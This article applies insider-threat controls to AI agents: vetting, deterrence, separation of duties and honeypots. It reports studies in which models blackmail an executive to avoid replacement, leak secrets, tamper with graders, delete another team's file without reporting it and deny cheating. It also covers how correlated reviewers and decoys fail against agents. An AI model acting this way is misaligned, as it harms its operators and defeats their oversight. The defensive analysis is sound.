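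Early intervention is the hard part to adapt to AI agents, because it assumes that an insider becomes a threat slowly enough for someone to notice. An employee may take years, but a misaligned agent may be ready to do harm from the day the company installs it. Martin and Mercer acknowledge in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that early warning signs are even harder to identify in AI than in people.

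The discussion so far concerns misaligned agents. When an outsider hijacks an agent, the motive belongs to whoever planted the instruction, often a stranger whose debts the company can't check. The company can't vet the operator of an attacker-run agent either. But an employee with a grievance can also turn the company's agent against it. Martin and Mercer give the example of disgruntled staff who use AI to fabricate customer complaints. The traditional warning signs still apply to these employees, and they matter most for anyone who can edit an agent's instructions, since that person could misdirect a thousand copies at once.

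### Sixteen models and two kinds of stress

Some employees turn hostile just before they leave. Martin and Mercer thought this danger had no obvious AI equivalent. In their view, current language models weren't self-aware, so an AI system was unlikely to turn hostile only because its owner planned to decommission it.

Later that year Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which tested almost exactly this. Sixteen models from several companies played Alex, an agent that could read a fictional company's email and send messages without approval. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive named Kyle was having an affair and planned to replace Alex that afternoon. In another, a supposed competitor asked for confidential defence blueprints. The researchers varied whether the model was threatened with replacement and whether its assigned goal conflicted with the company's new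 direction. They ran each combination 100 times per model.

| Model | Blackmail, threat and goal conflict | Blackmail, threat only | Leaked blueprints, goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |

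When neither stressor was present, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak was by Llama 4 Maverick, once in 100 runs. So stress can matter for agents too. Martin and Mercer's prediction about decommissioning failed, at least in simulation, because several models resorted to blackmail, whether or not they were self-aware.

However, the models didn't respond to the same stressors. The threat of replacement alone didn't lead GPT-4.1 to leak the blueprints, but a conflict between its goal and the company's did almost every time. Claude Opus 4 was more likely to leak them in response to the threat. A list of stressors that works for one model may therefore be wrong for another, whereas bereavement and debt put pressure on most people.

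The rates are also weak evidence of how often this would happen in an office. Anthropic repeatedly adjusted the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave, and closed off the honest options. For example, the emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that the board was unreachable. Models generally preferred ethical methods when they had any. Companies routinely replace models, yet Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time. A stressor that accompanies so much harmless work has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

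Knowing about stressors is still useful, because a company controls an agent's stressors far better than an employee's. It can't prevent a death in an employee's family, but it can keep plans to replace the agent out of the mailbox the agent reads, and check that the agent's assigned goal matches company policy. This is safer than waiting for concerning behaviour. In an earlier demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 sent a veiled threat seven minutes before its scheduled shutdown, which would have left a manager very little time to notice.

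Later models have broken rules under much more ordinary conditions. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which the model only had to complete a simulated cybersecurity exercise. It carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. The institute had switched off the filters that normally block such actions. In July 2026, during another test, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The closest human motive is probably an employee's wish to hit a target, which a vetting officer wouldn't think to ask about.

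The fraud triangle fits this kind of behaviour better than the critical path does. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the function that graded the work. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, so difficulty acted as pressure. In 72% of the cheating episodes, the model's written reasoning explicitly justified the shortcut, often as legitimate problem-solving, much as an embezzler claims to be "only borrowing" the money.

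Simple changes that made the shortcuts harder to use reduced cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The changes didn't require anyone to understand the models' motives, and the models were just as successful at their tasks afterwards.

### Vetting a person and testing a model

An employer checks an applicant's past because it can't experiment on her. It can't, for example, offer an accountant a thousand bribes in slightly different circumstances and count how many she accepts. A developer can do roughly that with a model. Martin and Mercer think it might be possible to evaluate a language model in a day, given enough resources.

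If a model's true rate of harm is *r* per run, the chance that it completes *n* test runs without doing anything harmful is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With 1,000 runs and a rate of 0.3%, that chance is about 5%, so a clean record makes rates above 0.3% unlikely. This is far more than anyone can establish about a person, but it may not be enough, because a company that runs a million sessions a year at a 0.3% rate could still have 3,000 harmful ones. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 with the same confidence takes about 300,000 clean runs.

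A model's vetting result applies to every copy, which makes a mistake more serious. If one in 1,000 employees is a thief, a company with 1,000 employees has one thief on average. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that a model has a harmful aim, and the company runs 1,000 copies, the average number of harmful insiders is also one. But there is a 99.9% chance that it has none and a 0.1% chance that it has 1,000. Wrongly clearing the model therefore lets in 1,000 harmful insiders, compared with one for an employee.

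A test covers every copy of a model only if the copies have the same instructions and similar work. In Anthropic's espionage scenario, Claude Opus 4 leaked the blueprints in 2% of runs when its assigned goal put ethical principles first, and in 84% when the goal concerned individual autonomy. A company should therefore clear the model together with its instructions and tools. The clearance should lapse when any of these changes, although Martin and Mercer warn that upgrades may get less scrutiny than the original system did. A model may also behave better if it recognises that it is being tested.

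The choice of model can greatly affect how often an agent cheats. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. The rates range from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting this.

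The highest cheating rate is almost 80 times the lowest. Probably nothing in a job applicant's file would separate good risks from bad ones so clearly. Smaller differences between models are weaker evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, but the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so part of the gap may be due to chance.

Other tests had different results. AISI ran each of several models 475 times on cybersecurity tasks. The cheating rates included 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI attributes much of the cheating to how developers train a model, not just to how capable it is. A company therefore can't assume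 a newer or more capable model will behave better or worse than the one it has tested.

Of the predispositions on the critical path, a history of breaking rules applies best to AI agents. Shaw and Sellers cite a study in which 30% of the insiders who attacked the computer systems of critical infrastructure had significant earlier violations, including arrests. Similar records are starting to accumulate for models. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, 25 of them involving both deception and actions beyond what the agent knew it was supposed to do.

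Small offences may also predict larger ones. Faisal mentions research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to worse misbehaviour. This is a reason to take Gray Swan's cheating rates seriously, though an agent that deletes a colleague's file to finish a chore is still very different from one that sells secrets.

Vetting interviews work poorly on AI agents. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited, the models did not consistently admit to attempts at cheating, and described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. A guilty employee might also lie, but an interviewer can check her answers with neighbours and former employers.

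### When offending pays

Punishment deters people who expect to lose by offending. Suppose an offender gains *G* if nobody catches him and suffers a penalty *F*, without keeping the gain, if somebody does. If the chance of detection is *p*, offending pays on average when

(1 − *p*)*G* > *pF*

which is the same as *p* < *G*/(*G* + *F*). For a theft worth £100,000 and a penalty that the thief would pay £400,000 to avoid, the threshold is 100,000/500,000, or 20%. He is deterred if he thinks the chance of detection is higher than that. If *F* is zero, the threshold is 100%, so only certain detection would deter him.

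An agent can't go to prison or lose a pension, so it isn't obvious what the penalty *F* could be. Martin and Mercer suggest decommissioning, but the prospect of replacement provoked much of the blackmail in Anthropic's tests. The suggestion and the test result are compatible, because a penalty deters only those who can avoid it by behaving well. An agent that will be replaced whatever it does has nothing more to lose, much like the dismissed employees who turn to sabotage.

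*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested whether the threat of an audit changes models' behaviour. It built on Anthropic's blackmail findings and used Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. The system prompt told each model that the chance of an audit was 0, 5, 10, 50 or 95%. As the stated chance rose, harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points, and the models' written reasoning mentioned that chance more often.

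The models didn't reliably change their behaviour when told that their actions would lead to layoffs among the engineers, or to the deactivation of other copies of the agent. They generally acknowledged these consequences.

This is encouraging for companies, since adding a sentence to a prompt is easy. But the models may not have been deterred in the way a thief is. With no penalty, offending is worthwhile even at a 95% chance of detection, because the other 5% still offers some gain. So either the models behaved as if they had something to lose, or the sentence worked in another way, perhaps because they took it as a sign that the company disapproved.

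Anthropic's earlier tests lend some support to that explanation. Plain instructions, including one not to use personal affairs as leverage, cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. The instructions did not mention an audit or a penalty, and the drop was larger than any in the deterrence experiment, although the prompts differed. The same instructions cut its leak rate only from 96% to 75%.

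The researchers also tried a prompt that described the scenario as an evaluation. Claude Opus 4's behaviour barely changed, DeepSeek-R1 misbehaved somewhat less, and Claude Sonnet 4 improved as much as it had when warned that an audit was likely. Sonnet 4's behaviour is consistent with treating the audit warning as a sign that it was in a test, and also with responding to any hint that somebody was watching.

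A better test of motive would keep the stated chance of an audit the same and vary the gain and the penalty. If a model weighs the gain against the risk of punishment, a lower chance of detection should be enough to deter it when the penalty is larger. If it is taking a hint about what the company wants, the wording should matter more than the numbers. It would also help to know how an agent behaves after discovering that the stated chance is false. A company can write "95%" without auditing anything, but an agent with access to the company's records might find out.

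In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested warnings on a larger group of 22 models, which attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The strictest prompt, which listed the prohibited actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more after being warned, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's infrastructure. Monitoring only web searches would therefore have overstated the improvement.

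If an agent's aim is to pass a test, automatic failure takes away the gain *G* and leaves the penalty *F* at zero, unlike a fine or a prison sentence. A bank likewise takes away a human thief's gain when it reverses a fraudulent transfer. This kind of deterrence doesn't require an agent to fear anything, but somebody has to detect the cheating and know what the agent was trying to gain.

The people behind hijacked and attacker-run agents can still go to prison, but a warning in a system prompt won't reach them. Martin and Mercer suggest persuading such people that the organisation would thwart and expose any attempt to manipulate its AI systems. That may be difficult if agents make their operators harder to trace. By the same formula, a penalty deters an attacker who faces a 20% chance of arrest if it exceeds four times his gain. If using an agent reduces that chance to 5%, the penalty must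 exceed nineteen times his gain.

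## Accomplices, informants and divided duties

An accomplice who is afraid of going to prison may talk to the police first, so a thief is often safer working alone. Employers therefore divide work so that nobody can complete a theft without help. AI agents can provide that help without adding a person who might talk. If a company has copies of one model check each other, it may have fewer independent checks than its records list.

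### The price of an accomplice

Suppose the accountant wants to steal £60,000 by paying a fake supplier, and a colleague has to approve every new supplier. She first has to find out whether he would join her, and if he refuses, he may report her before she has stolen anything. If he agrees, he will want a share. They then have to communicate without leaving evidence, tell the auditors the same story and trust each other for years.

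Sharing the money also makes her easier to deter. If she would pay £400,000 to avoid the penalty, then by the earlier deterrence formula a 13% chance of detection is enough to stop her stealing £60,000 on her own. If she has to give half the money to an accomplice, a 7% chance is enough, and the accomplice has probably made detection more likely.

People still collude often. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, the latest Report to the Nations from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases that its members investigated. Two or more people took part in 49% of them. The median loss was $55,000 with one fraudster, $125,000 with two and $324,000 with three or more. An equal split of the two-person median gives each partner $62,500, only $7,500 more than the median for a lone fraudster.

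The median fraud lasted 12 months in all three groups, so having more people who could talk didn't visibly shorten it. This may be because people who collude are better at getting around controls, which ACFE suggests also explains part of their larger losses.

### Divided duties, compulsory leave and money mules

Separation of duties gives the steps of a transaction to different people. For example, one person adds the supplier, another approves the invoice and a third releases the money. Two-person approval requires two people to agree to the same step. Both controls depend on different accounts belonging to different people. If an accountant can start one agent that requests payments and another that approves them, the log shows two accounts, but she controls both.

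Compulsory leave helps expose frauds that need daily attention. A clerk who steals one customer's payment can hide the gap with the next customer's payment, but then has to cover the second gap too. If the clerk must take two weeks off, a stand-in may notice. Only 27% of the organisations in ACFE's cases had compulsory leave or job rotation. Their median loss was $65,000, compared with $128,000 at the others, though organisations with such policies may also be better run.

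A company can give an agent's work to somebody else for a week, even though the agent doesn't need a holiday. A copy of the same model is a poor stand-in because it may accept the same odd entries, especially if it inherits the first agent's stored notes. The company should also suspend any scheduled jobs the agent has set up, which could keep hiding a theft.

Money mules are people who pass stolen money through their bank accounts, usually for a cut. A thief who wants to move £200,000 in payments of £5,000, using each account once, needs 40 accounts. If each mule keeps 10%, the thief loses £20,000. Any of the mules may also be able to identify the recruiter. Banks trace these networks by following the transfers and looking for accounts that share a phone or an address, or that send money on to the same place.

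An agent could recruit and instruct all 40 mules at once, with much less work and fewer human organisers. If it opened the accounts itself with forged documents, investigators would have no mules to question either. But the money would still have to move between accounts, leaving a trail of transfers.

### Tips

Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds in ACFE's 2026 report. Internal audit came next at 15%, followed by management review at 13%, and no other method found more than 5%. Employees sent 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. These figures cover only detected frauds, so they don't show how many frauds tips miss.

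Tips can also come from people who aren't accomplices, such as a colleague who notices that a supplier has no office or a customer who complains about a missing refund. When a company replaces nine of the ten people in its accounts department with agents, a fraudster has fewer possible accomplices, but there are also nine fewer people who might notice the fraud. Customers and suppliers can still notice it, so a tip line open to outsiders becomes more valuable.

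### Grimes's model of secrets

A simple model shows how the number of people who know a secret affects its chances of surviving. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumed that each conspirator has the same small chance *p* of leaking the secret in a year, by accident or on purpose, and that a single leak exposes everything. If *N* people leak independently, the chance that nobody leaks in a year is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Grimes treats the chance of at least one leak, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, as a yearly rate. The probability of exposure by year *t* is then

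*L* = 1 − exp(−*t*[1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ])

Grimes estimated *p* from three real scandals. The lowest estimate, about 4 in a million, came from the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden exposed after about six years. Grimes counted all 30,000 agency staff as conspirators, which deliberately makes people look good at keeping secrets. With that value of *p*, the results over ten years are:

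| People who know | Chance of exposure within ten years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% |
| 1,000 | 3.9% |
| 10,000 | 32% |
| 100,000 | 96% |

The original paper also applied this formula to groups that shrink as members die, and got a chance of past exposure that could fall over time, which is impossible. Five weeks later, *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced *t* times the yearly rate with the integral of the changing rate over time. The formula above still holds when *N* is constant.

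The yearly rate can't exceed 1, however many people know the secret, so for very large groups the estimate depends on the unit of time. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, works in weeks and finds that a secret shared by 2.1 million telecoms workers has an even chance of coming out within five weeks. Using a yearly rate instead gives 36 weeks.

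The choice of *p* matters much more. The estimate from a scandal over forensic testing at the FBI is about 60 times higher, which would raise the ten-year figure for 1,000 people from 3.9% to 89%. All three estimates come from secrets that got out, and nobody can count the ones that didn't. The model is better at showing why secrets are hard to keep among independent people than at predicting when a particular secret will come out.

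### What N means for copies of a model

If 100,000 copies of a model know about a fraud, *N* could be anywhere between 1 and 100,000. Copies that always make the same decision about reporting count as one conspirator, with a 0.004% chance of exposure in ten years. Copies that decide independently count as 100,000, with a 96% chance. (Both figures borrow *p* from people, since nobody has measured it for agents.)

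The right number probably depends on the type of leak. Training may lead every copy to make the same choice about whether to report a fraud, much as it gives them a shared style. Accidental leaks are more independent, because copies talk to different users about different things, and one might mention the secret when answering an innocent question.

A shared disposition can make a report much less likely, even when the average reporting rate is the same. Suppose half of all people would never report a fraud, and the other half each have a 1% chance of reporting it. If 1,000 people know about the fraud, the chance of at least one report is over 99%. Now suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model, and there is a 50% chance that the model never reports fraud and a 50% chance that each copy reports it 1% of the time. The chance of at least one report is then only about 50%. Adding another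 million copies wouldn't raise it above 50%, because they would all have the same disposition.

### Agents as informants

Some models do report other agents. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) put 1,260 agents running seven models into teams of three and gave each agent a coding task that was impossible to solve honestly. A scripted fourth teammate either said it had cheated and that "everyone does it", said it had left the failing test alone and reported the problem, or stayed silent.

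When the teammate admitted cheating, the two Claude models mentioned it in 87 to 97% of their final reports to the user, while the other five models did so in 0 to 20%. A company that relies on agents as informants therefore needs to test the particular model it uses. This experiment was also a fairly easy test, since the teammate confessed in a shared chat and the agents had no history with it.

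Agents cheated in 62.9% of attempts when their teammate said nothing, 66.2% when it admitted cheating and 55.7% when it reported the problem honestly. One short message was enough to recruit an accomplice, but only among models that didn't already always cheat or always refuse. Telling teams that a human auditor would read the chat doubled forbidden discussion, whereas human conspirators usually say less when they know somebody is listening.

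Some researchers want to create informants deliberately. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests paying agents a bounty for reporting suspicious patterns in other agents' behaviour, or adding "shadow agents" that only observe. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) proposes anonymous reports with encrypted evidence. The informant pays a deposit, and an agent that belongs to the conspiracy has to report it before the others carry it out.

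Anonymity protects a human informant from dismissal or revenge. An agent faces less risk, but its partners might exclude it or keep money it had deposited with them. Bounties are harder to adapt, because an agent has no use for money unless its developers have trained it to pursue rewards. An agent trained that way might invent conspiracies to collect bounties, so an independent party would have to verify each report.

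### Two reviewers who miss the same things

A company can also have a second agent check the first one's work. Suppose two reviewers each miss a share *m* of harmful acts. If their mistakes are independent, both miss *m*² of them. If the mistakes have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

The second term is the covariance, the extra overlap that comes from making the same mistakes. With *m* = 10%, the results are:

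| Correlation between mistakes | Harmful acts that both reviewers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 (identical) | 10% |

The values 0.36 and 0.26 come from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), which tested pairs of models on true and false claims using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. The average correlation between mistakes was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. By the formula, switching to a different family should have reduced shared misses somewhat, but the measured difference was small and inconsistent. Pairs accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of classifier, the order reversed.

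Accuracy also matters. If the reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.36, reducing each reviewer's miss rate from 10% to 5% cuts shared misses from 4.2% to 2.0%, a larger reduction than switching model families achieves. A company should therefore prioritize accuracy over a different model family when choosing a second reviewer. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, as do models with the same developer or architecture.

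Adding reviewers helps less than one would hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. With an average correlation of 0.39, the nine votes carried about as much information as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or 2.2, independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. By comparison, ten human answers carried as much information as four to six independent ones across three sets of questions.

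A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single reviewer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. This suggests that, to catch harmful acts, any one reviewer should be able to stop the work without a vote. That would cause more false alarms. If 15 independent reviewers each object to 1% of harmless acts, together they block 14% of them.

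A reviewer may also be lenient towards its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) found that models were less likely to flag a risky action when it appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation than when a user presented it in a new one. Merely telling a model that it had produced the action didn't have this effect. Starting a new conversation for each review is therefore an easy way to reduce this leniency, although it doesn't remove the mistakes that copies of a model share.

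Splitting payment and approval between two agents doesn't help if both read the same poisoned invoice, so the approver should get the supplier's bank details from a register that outsiders can't edit.

### Teams in which nobody checks

Reviewers can also fail because each agent leaves the problem to another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents, each with a project manager and eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told that the program should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

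Teams of agents running Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, built programs whose detection rate for sepsis was 59 percentage points lower than that of programs built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so a company can't use a model's capability to predict how safe a team of agents running it will be.

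The teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished sepsis program on real data, and less likely to fix a danger when they found one. Once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes, the average gap between single agents and teams shrank from 24 points to 4. This fits diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The evidence for this explanation was weaker on the news task.

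Peer review didn't reliably help, even when the researchers told reviewers to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer the safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program, and have the manager write a safety requirements document. All the teams ran on Claude models, so other models may need different remedies.

### Mistakes, diffused responsibility and collusion

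An approval log may look the same whether agents made a mistake, left the problem to each other or colluded. If one agent pays a false invoice and a second agent approves it, both may have believed the invoice was genuine, which is a shared mistake. The second agent may have noticed the new bank account but assumed checking it was someone else's job, which is diffused responsibility. Or it may have known the payment was theft and approved it to help the first agent, which is collusion.

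An investigator can separate these explanations by repeating the review with small changes. If the agent objects once its instructions make it responsible for checking bank details, diffused responsibility is the likely cause. If it still approves the payment, and also approves similar false invoices from unrelated agents, it is probably making a mistake. If it rejects those invoices but keeps approving its partner's, the investigator has reason to suspect collusion. The evidence isn't conclusive, because an agent that recognises the test may change its answers.

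Human conspirators usually have to talk to each other, and investigators look for their messages. Misaligned copies of a model might be able to collude without communicating. If training has given them the same unwanted aim, each could work out that the others will probably help, so a search for secret messages would find nothing. None of the experiments here shows copies colluding this way, but the possibility is a good reason not to let copies approve each other's most dangerous actions.

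### Dividing duties between people, models and software

Companies can give each duty to whoever is least likely to fail in the same way as the agent doing the work. For payments, the division might look like this:

| Duty | Who should do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Match the bank account to the supplier register and enforce payment limits | Fixed software | The rule is easy to write, and a planted instruction can't argue with it |
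| Look for anything odd in invoices and contracts | An accurate model different from the one making payments, in a new conversation | The work needs judgement, and there is too much of it for people |
| Add suppliers, change bank details and release large payments | Two people | Each can refuse, report the other and face punishment |
| Change an agent's instructions or replace its reviewer | Two people | One person could otherwise redirect every copy |
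| Record what happened | Software whose records no agent can edit | A dishonest agent could otherwise hide its actions |

Fixed software only enforces rules that somebody has thought of, and people who approve hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them. It therefore makes sense to reserve human approval for actions that are expensive or hard to reverse. Copies of one model can still share routine work, but the company shouldn't count their agreement as two approvals.

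A small business may not have enough staff to divide duties. A second reviewer is useful there even if the two reviewers share some mistakes. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, adding the second reviewer reduces missed harmful acts from 10% to 5.5%.

Naming a safety lead conflicts somewhat with dividing duties. Srinivasan and colleagues gave the lead the power to change anything, which worked well when every agent was cooperative. A misaligned or hijacked lead could do more damage than any other agent on the team. A company could instead let the lead inspect everything and stop the work, but require someone else to approve its changes. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test a lead with only those powers, so it is unclear how much of the benefit would remain.

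## Honeypots and planted files

A honeypot is a fake system that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so a single login is strong evidence of an intruder. Interpreting that login takes much less judgement than deciding whether an action is harmful, where two reviewers may make the same mistake. The signal doesn't depend on when the intruder sleeps or how he types, but it does require that intruders use the honeypot and everyone else avoids it, and AI agents may change both.

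### A file that nobody needs

Bait can be as small as one password. *PHANTOM* (2026), a proposal for generating realistic bait, lists fake user accounts, files, database records and login details as examples. It also describes honeywords, decoy passwords that a website stores alongside each user's real one. A thief who steals the passwords can't tell which one is real, and trying a decoy alerts the website. With nine decoys per user, a thief who picks at random sets off the alert nine times in ten.

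Suppose the accountant's employer puts a file called "bank logins" in a shared folder, although nobody needs it for work. Suppose also that thieves open the file in half of all thefts, and staff open it by mistake in one harmless session in a million. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5/0.000001 = 500,000, compared with 12 for night logins. If one session in 100,000 is harmful, the odds that a session in which someone opens the file is harmful are about 5 to 1. The ratio is high almost entirely because honest staff so rarely open the file, since thieves open it in only half of thefts.

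People open such a file out of curiosity, and in their haste they don't ask why it is there. *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* (2021) adds limited attention as another reason deception works, since an elaborate honeypot can take up so much of an intruder's attention that he neglects other targets. It also mentions confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as supporting what one already believes. Most things on a network are real, so intruders assume the bait is too, even when there are signs that it isn't.

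### The Tularosa study

The Tularosa study tested decoys on 139 professional red teamers, people whom organisations pay to attack their own systems. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues analysed the results for 123 of them in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (2021). Each spent a day attacking a private copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines. For 60 participants, the network also had 50 decoys, which answered scans much like real machines but resisted every attack. The researchers told some participants in each group, with and without decoys, that there might be deception on the network.

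Every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. They sent 35% of their network packets to decoys, and of their commands that included a machine's address, 52% included the address of a decoy. They sent 25% less data to the real machines than participants without decoys did.

Warning people about possible deception didn't protect them. Among those who faced decoys, the warned participants set off their first alert after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for the unwarned. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned participants went looking for the deception. Only 11 of them tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 in the unwarned group of the same size. The researchers found no evidence that the warning had led participants to avoid decoys, and they take the difference as a sign that the warned group had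 made less progress with its attacks. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and he also mistook several real machines for fakes, reporting that "every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

Some of the behaviour looks distinctly human. Participants who faced decoys but had not been warned about them received 3,015 failure messages from one well-known attack, nearly three times as many as any other group. They seem to have kept retrying because they blamed their tools or themselves rather than the network. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) reports that participants who believed in the deception were more likely to express confusion, self-doubt and frustration.

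But the main result can be explained with little psychology. Half of the machines were decoys, so someone choosing targets at random would have only about a 3% chance of avoiding decoys in the first five choices. Human bias may explain why participants stayed with a decoy. But they could have touched one simply because they didn't know which machines were real, and an agent arriving on an unfamiliar network wouldn't know either.

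### Attacking agents and bait

In a questionnaire, models fell for traps more often than people. *Hacking the Hackers* (Prinos, Brush and Denton, 2026), a summary of research for the security company Horizon3.ai, compared 21 models with 47 human red teamers from an earlier study. The models examined 174 samples of what an attacker might find while exploring a system, such as file listings and web traffic, and marked what they would attack. They fell for 78.5% of the traps, compared with 37% for people.

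When models identified a trap in their reasoning, they still attacked it 73% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned traps in 98% of its reasoning and attacked 73% of them, while Llama 4 Maverick mentioned traps in only 10% of its reasoning and attacked 68%.

The models probably chose more bait mainly because they chose more targets overall, rather than because they were easier to fool. They were about 2.1 times as likely as people to choose bait, but they were also 1.8 times as likely to identify a real weakness (77.6% compared with 44%). Marking a trap in a questionnaire also has no consequences, whereas touching one on a network can end the attack.

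Bait also distracted the models less than it distracted people. People targeted real weaknesses 22% less often when bait was present, but bait had no statistically significant effect on how often models did. An agent can go after both the decoy and the real target, so a company shouldn't count on decoys to keep agents away from its data.

In live attacks, the placement of bait matters. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) asked a small model to copy records from a test server that leaked a real access key. He placed decoys nearby, including a backup file with a fake key. In both runs with decoys, the agent ignored them, used the real key and copied the records in six requests. The agent already had the key it needed, but a curious person might have opened the backup file anyway.

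Ghifiardi then put a fake key where the real one had been. Another small model used it in 19 of 20 runs, and the server cut off its access each time. No agent got the records in these 20 runs, or in the 20 where he closed the leak without planting a fake key. The fake key therefore helped with detection but had no measured effect on prevention beyond that of closing the leak. The task also told the agent where to look, which made it more likely to find the fake key.

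In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested two stronger attackers, Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX. ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies had used in real intrusions, ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Before each attack, a model read the web application's code and planned fake pages and passwords. Once a visitor revealed itself as an attacker, a router sent all its later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

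| Attacker and tasks | Real break-ins without the defence | With planned bait and routing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks used to design the defence | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 (31 valid runs) |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

The router identified ARTEX after a median of six requests on the first set of tasks and five on the second. In only 23 of the 51 valid ARTEX runs did this happen because the agent first touched a fake page or another decoy. In the other 28, the router identified ARTEX because it attacked a part of the application that the planner had expected attackers to target. Roh and colleagues didn't test simply blocking the visitors that the router identified, which might have protected the application equally well.

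ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs, counting both these and similar runs with an extended version of the defence. In five of those 30, it called something else a decoy in the same report. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs. Both attackers had instructions to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, so a general warning evidently didn't protect ARTEX.

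### Harmless agents that look everywhere

Harmless agents can weaken the signal from a planted file even if every attacker opens it. Suppose the accountant's employer installs agents that answer questions by searching the shared folders. They run 1% of harmless sessions and open the "bank logins" file in a tenth of those, which is about 1,000 sessions in a million. The same million sessions still include ten thefts, and thieves open the file in five of them.

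| Invented scenario | Alerts from thefts | Alerts from harmless sessions | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| File opened, no search agents | 5 | 1 | 83% |
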